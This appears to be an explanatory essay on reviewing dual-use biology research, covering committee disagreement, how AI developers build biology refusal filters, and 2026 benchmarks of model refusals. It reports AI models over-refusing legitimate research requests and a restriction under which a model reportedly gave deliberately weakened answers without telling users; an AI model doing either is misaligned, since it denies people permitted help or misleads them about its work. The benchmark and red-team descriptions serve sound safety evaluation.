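Greene and colleagues expect committees to vary less than individuals, because members can pool what they know. The best evidence on this comes from a different kind of review, in which scientists score grant applications for quality. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and gave each the same pool of applications for cancer research. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels, although the researchers had expected it to bring the panels closer together.

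Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured reviewers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

The likely cause was discussion among reviewers about what the scores meant. NIH's scale uses words such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" without defining them, so each panel worked out its own interpretation. Committees that review dangerous research likewise have to interpret "significant" and "substantial". A grant score is not a judgment about danger, and a legal definition may produce more agreement among reviewers than a nine-point scale. But a committee whose members agree easily still has little reason to think that another committee would have reached the same conclusion.

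Other studies of grant review found similar results. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes four proposals that went to two panels, one of scientists and one that also included community members. Both panels started with the same scores and written comments but reached different scoring decisions on all four. Some studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that panel discussion changes the funding decision for only 10% to 13% of proposals.

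The 2026 policy sends every doubtful project to one federal panel, which should remove the differences between panels. It would not show whether an equally qualified second panel would have made the same decisions. Australia's medical research council tested two panels in a randomized trial of a fellowship program. Having two independent panels score the applications improved agreement and made the funding decisions more reliable, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Using two panels also requires more reviewers, and few people can judge dangerous pathogen research.

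An easier measure is to have each member form an opinion in private and present it in full before the discussion starts, so that even a lone dissenter would be heard. Greene and colleagues recommend this because groups tend to fix on the first idea they hear and to defer to confident or senior members.

### Training, forms and clearer rules

Training has a mixed record. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial with 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation. Half received reports comparing their scores with their colleagues', and the rest received only general information. The personal reports did not bring scores closer together. The paper's background section describes a more encouraging experiment, in which reliability was 0.89 after an online course and 0.61 after written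 information alone. But the participants only had to match ratings to criteria that already corresponded to them, which is much easier than judging a real proposal.

Retraining the strictest and most lenient reviewers would probably not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that individual reviewers' stable habits explained only 3.1% of the disagreement. About 24% came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others, and over half remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only a little.

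There is little evidence on whether forms help reviewers assess DURC. Greene and colleagues had the students rate each project before and after answering the questions from the government's guide, and the average rating barely changed. An average can stay the same while individual ratings move closer together or further apart, so this doesn't rule out some benefit. A better form might ask reviewers to spell out what could be harmed and how, as Greene and colleagues suggest. The committee could then see whether its members disagreed about the virus, the attacker or the acceptable level of risk.

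A sentence in the instructions could settle some disagreements, such as whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. To settle others, a committee would need facts it may not have, such as how often projects of a certain kind succeed or roughly how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. Where reviewers already agree, a rule could replace the discussion. Participants recommended better security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so better security could become the default for work on psychoactive drugs.

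*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) proposes standard screening questions on application forms, a national panel for contentious cases, and compulsory training that uses real controversies such as the bird flu papers. Past cases would show new reviewers how others had reasoned, though the best-known ones became famous because experts never agreed on them. More ordinary cases may become easier to find because, since June 2025, NIH has required the institutions it funds for genetic engineering to publish their biosafety committees' minutes. Researchers could use these minutes to check whether different committees treat similar projects alike.

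None of these measures would settle how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues suggest following the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. It sets a limit so low that nearly everyone would accept the remaining risk, then requires whatever precautions are necessary to stay below it. A similar limit for biology would give committees a common standard, but they would still have to estimate whether a project met it. That is harder than for a reactor, because most reactor accidents begin with a mechanical failure or human error, while an attacker chooses the time and place and may use techniques that don't exist yet.

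Reviewers also have less need to agree on the size of a risk when the precautions are easy to take. For example, planning how to publish sensitive results takes little effort, and participants endorsed such a plan in 58 of the study's 100 assessments. But an easy precaution would not have satisfied the two experts who wanted to stop the insect project, because the form reserved that answer for cases where no other option could deal with the risk.

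## How AI developers turn a category into a filter

A committee can debate each project as it arrives, but a company that runs an AI filter has to settle most disagreements in advance because the filter has only seconds to decide on a request. The company chooses what harm to prevent, writes rules, produces examples, trains a classifier on them, sets the score at which the classifier blocks a request, and decides what the user gets instead. The questions that divided reviewers come up at several of these steps, and each answer applies to every user.

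### Choosing the harm to prevent

Unlike federal policy, which starts with the experiment, AI developers start by considering a person who wants a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic each use two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions for vetted users.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
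|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | "Critical": the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
| Anthropic | "CB-1": the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "CB-2": a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would need to develop a new weapon |

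The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar test. A model meets it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with such weapons to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

All of these thresholds are narrower than the federal definition of DGOF research, because they concern deliberate attacks and leave out accidents.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. It scored about 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 31% for a virologist near the top fifth of those tested. OpenAI treats the model as "High" as a precaution. Anthropic likewise isn't fully confident that its models have CB-1 capabilities, but acts as if they do.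 Neither company thinks these models have reached the higher threshold.

The thresholds determine when a company needs strong safeguards, but not which questions to block. To decide that, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and used them to map the stages of making a weapon. This required the same guesses about attackers that virologists and intelligence analysts struggled with over the bird flu papers. OpenAI makes the decision itself, but it asks for outside advice. It invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on scenarios for the "Critical" level.

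Experts interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) complained that the field had produced many tests of AI models without first agreeing on how much risk to tolerate. They said nobody can turn a test result into policy without a red line. For example, no one has set a standard for judging whether a score of 56% in virology is alarming or tolerable.

### Writing the rules

Anthropic has published the most about the next step. It trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. (The company also uses this word for its statement of how Claude should behave.) When Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, it gave the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

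Most biology is harder to classify. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people isolate toxins would have hindered this research, but a rule that allowed anything with a medical purpose would help anyone who claimed to have one.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The new version was meant to let through far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology, and to give health workers more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model if Anthropic considers them dual-use.

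Anthropic settled much of what committees argue about when it wrote that rule. A DURC label only prompts a committee to review research more closely, but under Anthropic's rule, being dual-use is enough for a block. The company also uses "dual-use" much more broadly than the government does. Scientists on many of the 775 NIH pathogen and toxin projects that were not labeled DURC in 2012 would probably have trouble getting Fable's help with their work.

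OpenAI sorts content with a "threat taxonomy", which classifies dangerous material by type and level of risk. It has not published the whole taxonomy, but it gives examples of the dual-use help it restricts, including troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. These are examples of practical laboratory help, so a student who asks why some respiratory viruses spread faster than others should presumably get an answer.

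OpenAI restricts laboratory help because it thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice attacker is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that lets an experienced scientist see why an experiment failed. If attackers mostly lack ideas or a good plan instead, the restrictions would target the wrong kind of help.

### Producing and labeling examples

A classifier learns mainly from examples, so the developer has to supply text that the rules forbid and text that they allow. In Anthropic's method, a language model writes many of these examples. The developer asks it for requests and answers of both kinds, varying the language and style. Each example gets its label from the instruction that produced it, so no expert has to read them all. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did for its August update.

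Writing examples to order is much faster than assembling a panel, but it hides disagreement. If the eight experts who split over the iGEM insect project had labeled a request from that team, their disagreement would have appeared in the data. An example written to order has one label, which reflects the view of whoever wrote the rule. A classifier that reproduces those labels perfectly has learned the rule, but its accuracy is not evidence that the rule is right.

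To train Astra to respond safely, OpenAI uses a mixture of invented examples, real conversations and hybrids based on its threat scenarios. Real conversations show how people phrase their questions, which a rule writer may not foresee. They also include requests that nobody would have invented to fit a category, and these are likely to be the hardest to label.

### Training the classifier

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are versions of Claude. Anthropic either trains them further for the task or only gives them instructions. It can run several at once, each detecting a different kind of harm.

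OpenAI uses two systems. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject. If it is, a slower model uses reasoning to place the answer in the threat taxonomy and blocks it if the risk is high. The fast classifier's task resembles checking a list, and reviewers would rarely disagree about the result. The slower model makes the disputed judgments, but only for a small part of the traffic.

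For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an answer. If the system detects signs in them that harmful text is coming, it pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

However good its rules and training, a classifier can only filter the conversations it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

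### Setting the score

A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. The choice depends on how the developer compares the two kinds of error. Suppose that missing a hazard is *R* times as bad as blocking a legitimate request, and that a certain request has a probability *p* of being hazardous. Answering it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is the better choice if

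*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as an over-refusal, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hazardous. A colleague who thinks it is only 100 times as bad would block only those above about 1%. They could agree on the facts of every request and still disagree about whether to block those between 0.1% and 1%. Reviewers who differ on how much risk is acceptable have the same disagreement, but in a filter, a developer can settle it by changing one number.

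The filter's score measures how well a text fits the forbidden category, not the chance that its author is dangerous. Hazardous examples are much more common in training data than in real conversations, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a tiny real risk. Developers therefore have to test the cutoff and adjust it.

Anthropic illustrates its own choice with a diagram that divides biology into clearly harmful content, dual-use content, a "safety margin" and clearly harmless content. The classifier blocks requests in the margin even though they are very likely harmless. The August update narrowed this margin, as the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

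The diagram distinguishes two groups of users whose questions are blocked. A nurse whose question falls in the margin might get an answer if the classifier improves. Even a perfect classifier would block a virologist whose question is truly dual-use, and the virologist can get an answer only if Anthropic changes the rule or grants special access.

### Deciding what happens after a block

Fable users see a notice when the biology filter switches them to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's restrictions on Fable's help with some AI research, under which the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Critics said a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. A hidden restriction could do more harm in biology, because a scientist might rely on a poor answer in the laboratory.

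When a weaker model answers blocked requests, a wrongly blocked user gets a worse answer instead of none. Each over-refusal therefore does less harm, and the developer can justify a lower cutoff. A researcher who needs the best model for a hard problem loses much more than someone with an everyday question, who may barely notice the difference.

Anthropic can also steer an answer by adjusting how Claude interprets a request. OpenAI blocks individual answers. After reviewing an account that repeatedly sets off alarms, it can move the account to a stricter setting, in which Astra declines a wider range of dual-use requests. OpenAI can also suggest that the user apply for special access, cut off advanced biology help or close the account.

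Account review is the part of these systems most like a committee, because a person can look at a pattern of behavior and not just a few lines of text. But that pattern has to form first, so the review usually happens after the model has answered some of the questions.

### From weapons to dual-use biology

Anthropic's category has grown quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers blocked "a narrow class of potentially harmful information", and it ran them only on the Claude Opus 4 family. In its safeguards report from that year, it called the tasks it wanted to prevent "uses of concern". By February 2026, it was calling its refusal lines "quite broad" on the relevant topics. At that point, its only safeguard against the development of new weapons was to keep testing what its models could do. Four months later, it launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked.

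Anthropic widened its filter to restrict dual-use research biology because Mythos 5.1 was so capable, although the company had concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2. It based that conclusion on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 gives some support to that caution. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with it typically rated its help at 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, teams of PhD-level biologists worked with AI specialists and the model on a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of specialists in plant disease. However, this exercise included only five biologists, and defending a crop is a different task from building a weapon.

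OpenAI's published examples suggest a narrower category than Anthropic's, centered on practical help with dangerous work. The difference may be smaller in practice, but neither company has published enough to compare the two request by request. Anthropic has described its biology rules without publishing them, and it removed passages from its February risk report to protect public safety, including an entire subsection on safeguards. OpenAI withholds its threat scenarios and full safeguards report, though it has shown the scenarios to a few trusted outsiders.

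Companies have a good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed list of what they block is also a list of what they think an attacker needs. But the secrecy makes their rules hard to criticize. Scientists could read the government's definition of DGOF research and point out that "substantial risk" was vague, whereas a virologist whose question gets blocked can't check whether the cause was a deliberate rule, the safety margin or a mistake.

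### The case for a broad category

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic's main argument for a broad filter is that the same question can help a researcher or an attacker (Anthropic). It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. If so, a filter that blocks only obvious weapons questions will mostly catch careless or merely curious people.

A broad category also requires less foresight. A developer drawing a narrow one has to know which steps matter most to an attacker, and nobody knows this well for new weapons. A crude filter is also quick to build. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users who never ask about biology. This is a strong argument for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, because the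 delay then falls entirely on biologists.

### The case for a narrow category

A broad filter hinders legitimate researchers. People interviewed by NTI suggested that safeguards often restrict benevolent use, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. How much this matters depends partly on the medical value of research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which GAO's experts disagreed about. But blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design also affects a great deal of research that doesn't make anything more dangerous.

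People can also agree more easily on a narrow category. Even the Lemon-Relman committee agreed on suppressing detailed recipes for weapons, though not on what counts as such a recipe. A filter limited to clear steps towards a weapon would let most of the disputed research through.

The evidence on how much AI helps novices is mixed. NTI summarizes a randomized trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant advantage at laboratory tasks. It also describes a smaller study in which people with AI completed more of the work, but too few took part to rule out chance. In another study, AI helped substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. If laboratory skill is still the main obstacle, developers could block practical troubleshooting and allow most explanations, roughly as OpenAI seems to do. However, models are now much better than those in the trial,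 so its result is weak support for relaxing a filter today.

The narrow category seems better for a model that helps mainly with known weapons, because specialists can identify the steps that matter. The case for the broad category is stronger for a model that might help invent new weapons, because nobody can list the steps in advance. Anthropic's restrictions broadly follow this logic, although the company applied the broad category before it thought its model might help invent new weapons.

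### Leaving data out of the training

A company can filter requests only if they pass through its computers, and with many specialized biology models they don't. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, for example, released its protein design tool RFdiffusion3 as open-source software, so people can run it on their own machines. The developer of an open model has to limit the model's abilities before releasing it, such as by leaving some data out of its training.

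The best-known example is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a California research organization, released with partners in 2025. Its developers trained it on DNA from across the tree of life but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses.

Like other list-based rules, this one is easy to apply, because biologists already record which hosts a virus infects and nobody has to estimate how likely misuse is. The developers still had to make the disputed judgment, but only once, when they decided what the rule would cover.

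An exclusion for viruses covers smallpox and pandemic flu but misses other dangerous agents, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. It also covers many viruses that are harmless to people, including plant viruses and adeno-associated virus, which causes no known disease and which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. A rule aimed at smallpox therefore makes the model less helpful to scientists trying to improve those therapies.

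Excluding genomes from training data works best if the model can't make up for them with what it learned elsewhere. NTI reports that biological models still struggle with cases very different from their training data, particularly with predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. This weakness is encouraging for exclusion, but it may not last as models improve. The excluded genomes also remain in public databases, so other developers can still train on them.

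The method is less suited to a general assistant such as Claude. A model that had never read about viruses would be of little use to a nurse. Many of the same facts also appear in textbooks, news stories and medical advice, and assistants can search the web and read documents users supply, which may contain what the developer left out. A company could remove a small set of specific papers, but it would have to decide which ones are dangerous, and the NSABB needed two votes to decide that about the bird flu studies.

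Some biosecurity researchers want to sort data into several levels instead of using a single cutoff. Their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the containment levels used for laboratories, would leave most biological data open and place increasing restrictions on the small share most useful for making pathogens more dangerous. A genome alone might stay public, while measurements of which changes make a virus more transmissible would be restricted. This would spare much of the harmless research that Evo 2's rule affects. But the people assigning the levels would face the same questions as a review committee about likely misuse and possible benefits when data fell near a boundary.

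Grading would also need to cover data that companies hold privately. According to NTI, private datasets are becoming an important source of progress in biological AI, and some developers don't publish their data or let outsiders use the models trained on it. Secrecy keeps such data away from most attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company has graded the data.

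## What tests of the filters show

AI companies keep most of their filter rules secret, so outsiders study the filters by sending prompts to the models and counting refusals. To judge which refusals are mistakes, they must first decide which prompts are hazardous, which is the same problem that divides review committees.

Three teams published tests in 2026, and each defined dangerous research differently. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes only prompts on which a group of experts reached consensus. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) takes its risk levels from official lists of organisms and toxins. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combines legitimate tasks adapted from published papers with invented tasks that conceal a hazard.

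| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the line | Expert consensus | Official lists | Published papers for legitimate tasks, invented scenarios for hazardous ones |
| Size | 542 prompts | 141 prompts | 107 tasks |
| Tested | 52 models | 19 models | 10 models in 16 setups |
| Hazardous prompts refused | 5.6% to 96.4% | 0% to 100% | 1% to 62% |
| Harmless or legitimate prompts refused | About 0% to 23.7% | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% |
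| Authors' employers | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization | Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company | Mainly LatchBio and American Wetware, two companies |

### Prompts that experts agreed on

Fifteen specialists wrote BioTIER's prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The team sorted the prompts into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, which a model should refuse to answer for nearly everyone. The second has 149 on dual-use research, which a model should refuse to answer for the general public but could answer for verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. Many of these are "close-to-boundary" prompts, the team's term for innocent questions about risky subjects such as virology.

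Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, with no follow-up questions. Three other AI models then voted on whether the reply contained what the prompt had requested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, the highest share, and the least cautious model refused 5.6%. No open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) refused even half. The graders ignored whether an answer was correct, so a low refusal rate shows that a model has weak safeguards, but not that it would be much use to an attacker.

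Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode". That is a fair description of the group, but many of the models also refused few hazardous prompts, so it is unsurprising that they refused few harmless ones. The eight models that refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts were all versions of Claude, and they refused between 10.6% and 23.7% of the harmless ones.

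At least for the two Claude models that over-refused most, the mistakes were concentrated in prompts close to the boundary. Claude was also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as requests for practical help. There therefore seems to be some trade-off between refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones among the strictest models, though it is weaker among less strict ones. OpenAI's o3-pro refused 76.1% of the hazardous prompts and still answered at least 95% of the harmless ones.

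SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes, so it has some interest in showing that models give out dangerous information. Several AI firms and two philanthropic funders helped pay for the test. According to the paper, the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

### Risk levels from official lists

All of RefusalBench's prompts are about designing or analyzing proteins. They come in 47 groups of three, with the same task but a different target in each prompt. The "benign" target is a human protein. The "borderline" target comes from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The "dual-use" target comes from a select agent or an organism that requires the highest containment, or is a protein that a standard database labels as a toxin. In one group, for example, the task is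 to design a new protein that binds tightly to a human receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use).

Anyone can check these labels, and the testers could not adjust them after seeing the results. But like other list-based rules, the labels don't account for the user's purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context.

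Across all three levels, the share of the same prompts that each model refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The team found no sign that a developer's country affected refusals, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The company made a large difference, with the odds of a refusal about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest (plausible range about 6 to 78). Claude's refusals also depended on the task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

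Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy, and in a smaller trial Claude refused every borderline and dual-use prompt no matter how the team changed the background instructions. This suggests a provider-side filter was responsible. In the same trial, when the team told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, it refused 62% of the benign prompts, up from 42%. The trial included only 12 benign prompts, but the claim didn't help. This behavior is reasonable for a system that can't check credentials, but frustrating for a scientist who has them.

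All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence and write from the point of view of people who build automated research systems, in which a single refusal can stop a long series of tasks. The company would presumably benefit if models refused less.

### Youden's J

A model can reach a high refusal rate by recognizing hazards or by refusing nearly everything. To distinguish the two, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine:

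*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous prompts that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of harmless prompts that it answers. A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. A model that answers everything or refuses at random also scores 0. A negative score means the model refuses harmless prompts more often than hazardous ones.

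The team counts the dual-use prompts as hazardous and the benign ones as harmless, and leaves out the borderline ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and answered 97.0% of the benign ones. Its J is therefore 0.817 + 0.970 − 1 = 0.787, the highest of the 19 models. Six models refused more often overall.

| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | J |
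|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 0.38 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hardly distinguishes between benign and dual-use prompts, yet it looks safest by the first column. By the same measure, Claude looks safer in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.5, although the only change in this test was that the newer model refused more benign prompts. The older model already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement. If Anthropic tightened its filter to catch better-disguised requests, RefusalBench would have recorded only the extra refusals of benign prompts.

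J also depends on which prompts the tester counts as hazardous. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that openly seek harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those but only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so its J is 0.92 when measured on the openly harmful prompts and 0.13 on the dual-use ones. Readers who regard most toxin research as legitimate would consider this model close to ideal, but it would rank among the weaker ones for readers who want the public kept away from such research.

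Changing the test can also reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on RefusalBench, well below Grok 4.20. Applying the same formula to the BioTIER results from May gives Opus 4.6 at least 0.80 and Grok at most 0.78.

Kimi's result is odder, because BioTIER's testers found that Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of their hazardous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The model may be especially likely to refuse prompts about protein design, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference. The two teams may also have used the model through services with different filters. Until someone explains the difference, Kimi's place at the top of the first column is somewhat doubtful.

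J is also limited because it counts every reply as either a refusal or an answer. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial, hedged help with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this kind of reply 64% of the time. The team graded how far the models complied, not what the replies would let someone do, so it couldn't say whether partial help would be useful to an attacker.

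### Legitimate tasks and concealed hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal is closer to how a laboratory might use AI. The models work as agents that can open files, run software and carry out a task in several steps. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. Each of the 61 "Routine" tasks comes with a reference to a published study in which it would have been relevant. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and resemble ordinary research, but an agent that analyzes the material properly should find a serious danger with little scientific value to justify it.

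Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times in each of 16 setups, each pairing a model with software that lets it use tools. The setups refused between 7% and 74% of Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of Red-Team tasks. Nearly every setup refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards, which would make its J negative.

J is a harsh measure here for two reasons. The Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", according to the paper, so a cautious developer might want to refuse some of them. An agent can also fail a Red-Team task because it doesn't understand the biology, even if it would refuse once it did, so the low scores reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of caution.

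The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the setups, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to the wording of a request. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if some companies were simply stricter than others about all biology. The 16 setups also come from only four companies, and half of the setups use Claude. The Routine tasks provide stronger evidence, since they contained more alarming vocabulary than the Red-Team tasks and drew more refusals.

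Most refusals came from provider-side filters, which can stop a task before the model has examined it. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues suggest that giving models more room to reason would help. When they asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 also refused more legitimate work, and in one setup the model itself declined 20% of the Routine tasks. Too few tasks got past the filters to tell whether reasoning helps models distinguish harmful tasks from legitimate ones or only makes them refuse more often.

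The authors' employers have a clear interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post announcing the results, criticizes "refusal-first" behavior. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the paper, who describes his "daily experience" of using leading AI models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". His experience is evidence of a real problem, but it also means that the team expected to find over-refusal before starting the study.

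### Why over-refusal looks rare in one test and common in another

SecureBio reports that over-refusal is uncommon, but the companies report that it is widespread. The choice of models explains some of the difference. BioTIER's 52 models include many older and more permissive ones, while BioSecBench-Refusal covers ten recent models from companies that run provider-side filters. Bias may also contribute, since each result suits the people who published it.

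But the results also differ from test to test for a single model. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but refused about 44% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and 58% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. The content of the tests must account for much of the difference.

The teams differ most in how they treat dual-use work. BioTIER's second set includes general methods for engineering viruses and for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Many virologists use these methods, but BioTIER counts a public model's refusal to discuss them in detail as correct. Wintermute and colleagues would probably count some of the same requests as legitimate, because scientists have published work that depended on these methods.

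The tests classify requests for toxin-binding proteins differently. A published example of a Routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal is designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. RefusalBench classifies a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin as dual-use. A model that refuses both requests loses points for over-refusal on the first test and gains points for sensitivity on the second.

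The harmless prompts in BioTIER are also easier for a filter to tell from the hazardous ones, because they tend to be shorter and more conceptual. The requirement for consensus probably also removed many disputed prompts. A Routine task has several steps, and a block at any step can end the whole task.

The results are compatible if they describe different users. Most models will rarely refuse a student's question about how vaccines work, but models from at least the stricter companies will often refuse to help a scientist with a real project on a pathogen.

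Those refusals are not necessarily mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a model that refuses their Routine tasks is stricter than the journals that published the research. That is true, but journals have rarely rejected papers for security reasons, and they eventually published both bird flu papers. Anthropic also deliberately set a rule for its Fable 5 model that blocks molecular design. If the company applied a similar rule to Opus 4.7, many of the "false positives" in RefusalBench were requests it meant to block.

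### When hazardous requests are rare

None of these tests resembles a normal day's traffic. Hazardous prompts make up almost three-quarters of BioTIER, while real attackers must be very rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are hazardous, and its filter catches 95% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 hazardous requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

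| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Answered | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

This filter's J is 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.94, higher than any model's main score on RefusalBench. Yet more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. A company that sent every blocked request to a human reviewer would need about 106 reviews to find each hazardous one.

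The filter prevents 95 hazardous answers but wrongly blocks 9,999 users, so it does more good than harm if one missed hazard is at least about 105 times as bad as one over-refusal. Most people would accept that tradeoff for a weapon that could kill thousands, but they might not for an answer that would save an attacker an hour of library research.

A second filter catches 80% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Compared with the first, it misses 15 more hazardous requests but refuses about 9,000 fewer legitimate users. The first filter has the higher J (0.94 against 0.80), but it is the better choice only if a missed hazard is more than about 600 times as bad as an over-refusal.

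J doesn't show this choice, because it weights a percentage point of missed hazards the same as a percentage point of over-refusals. In this example, one percentage point is one hazardous request or 9,999 harmless ones, so anyone who picks the filter with the highest J is treating one missed hazard as being as bad as 9,999 over-refusals, probably without realizing it. That ratio may be right for a pandemic weapon, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

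### Scores that changed within weeks

Test results also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on July 2 with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
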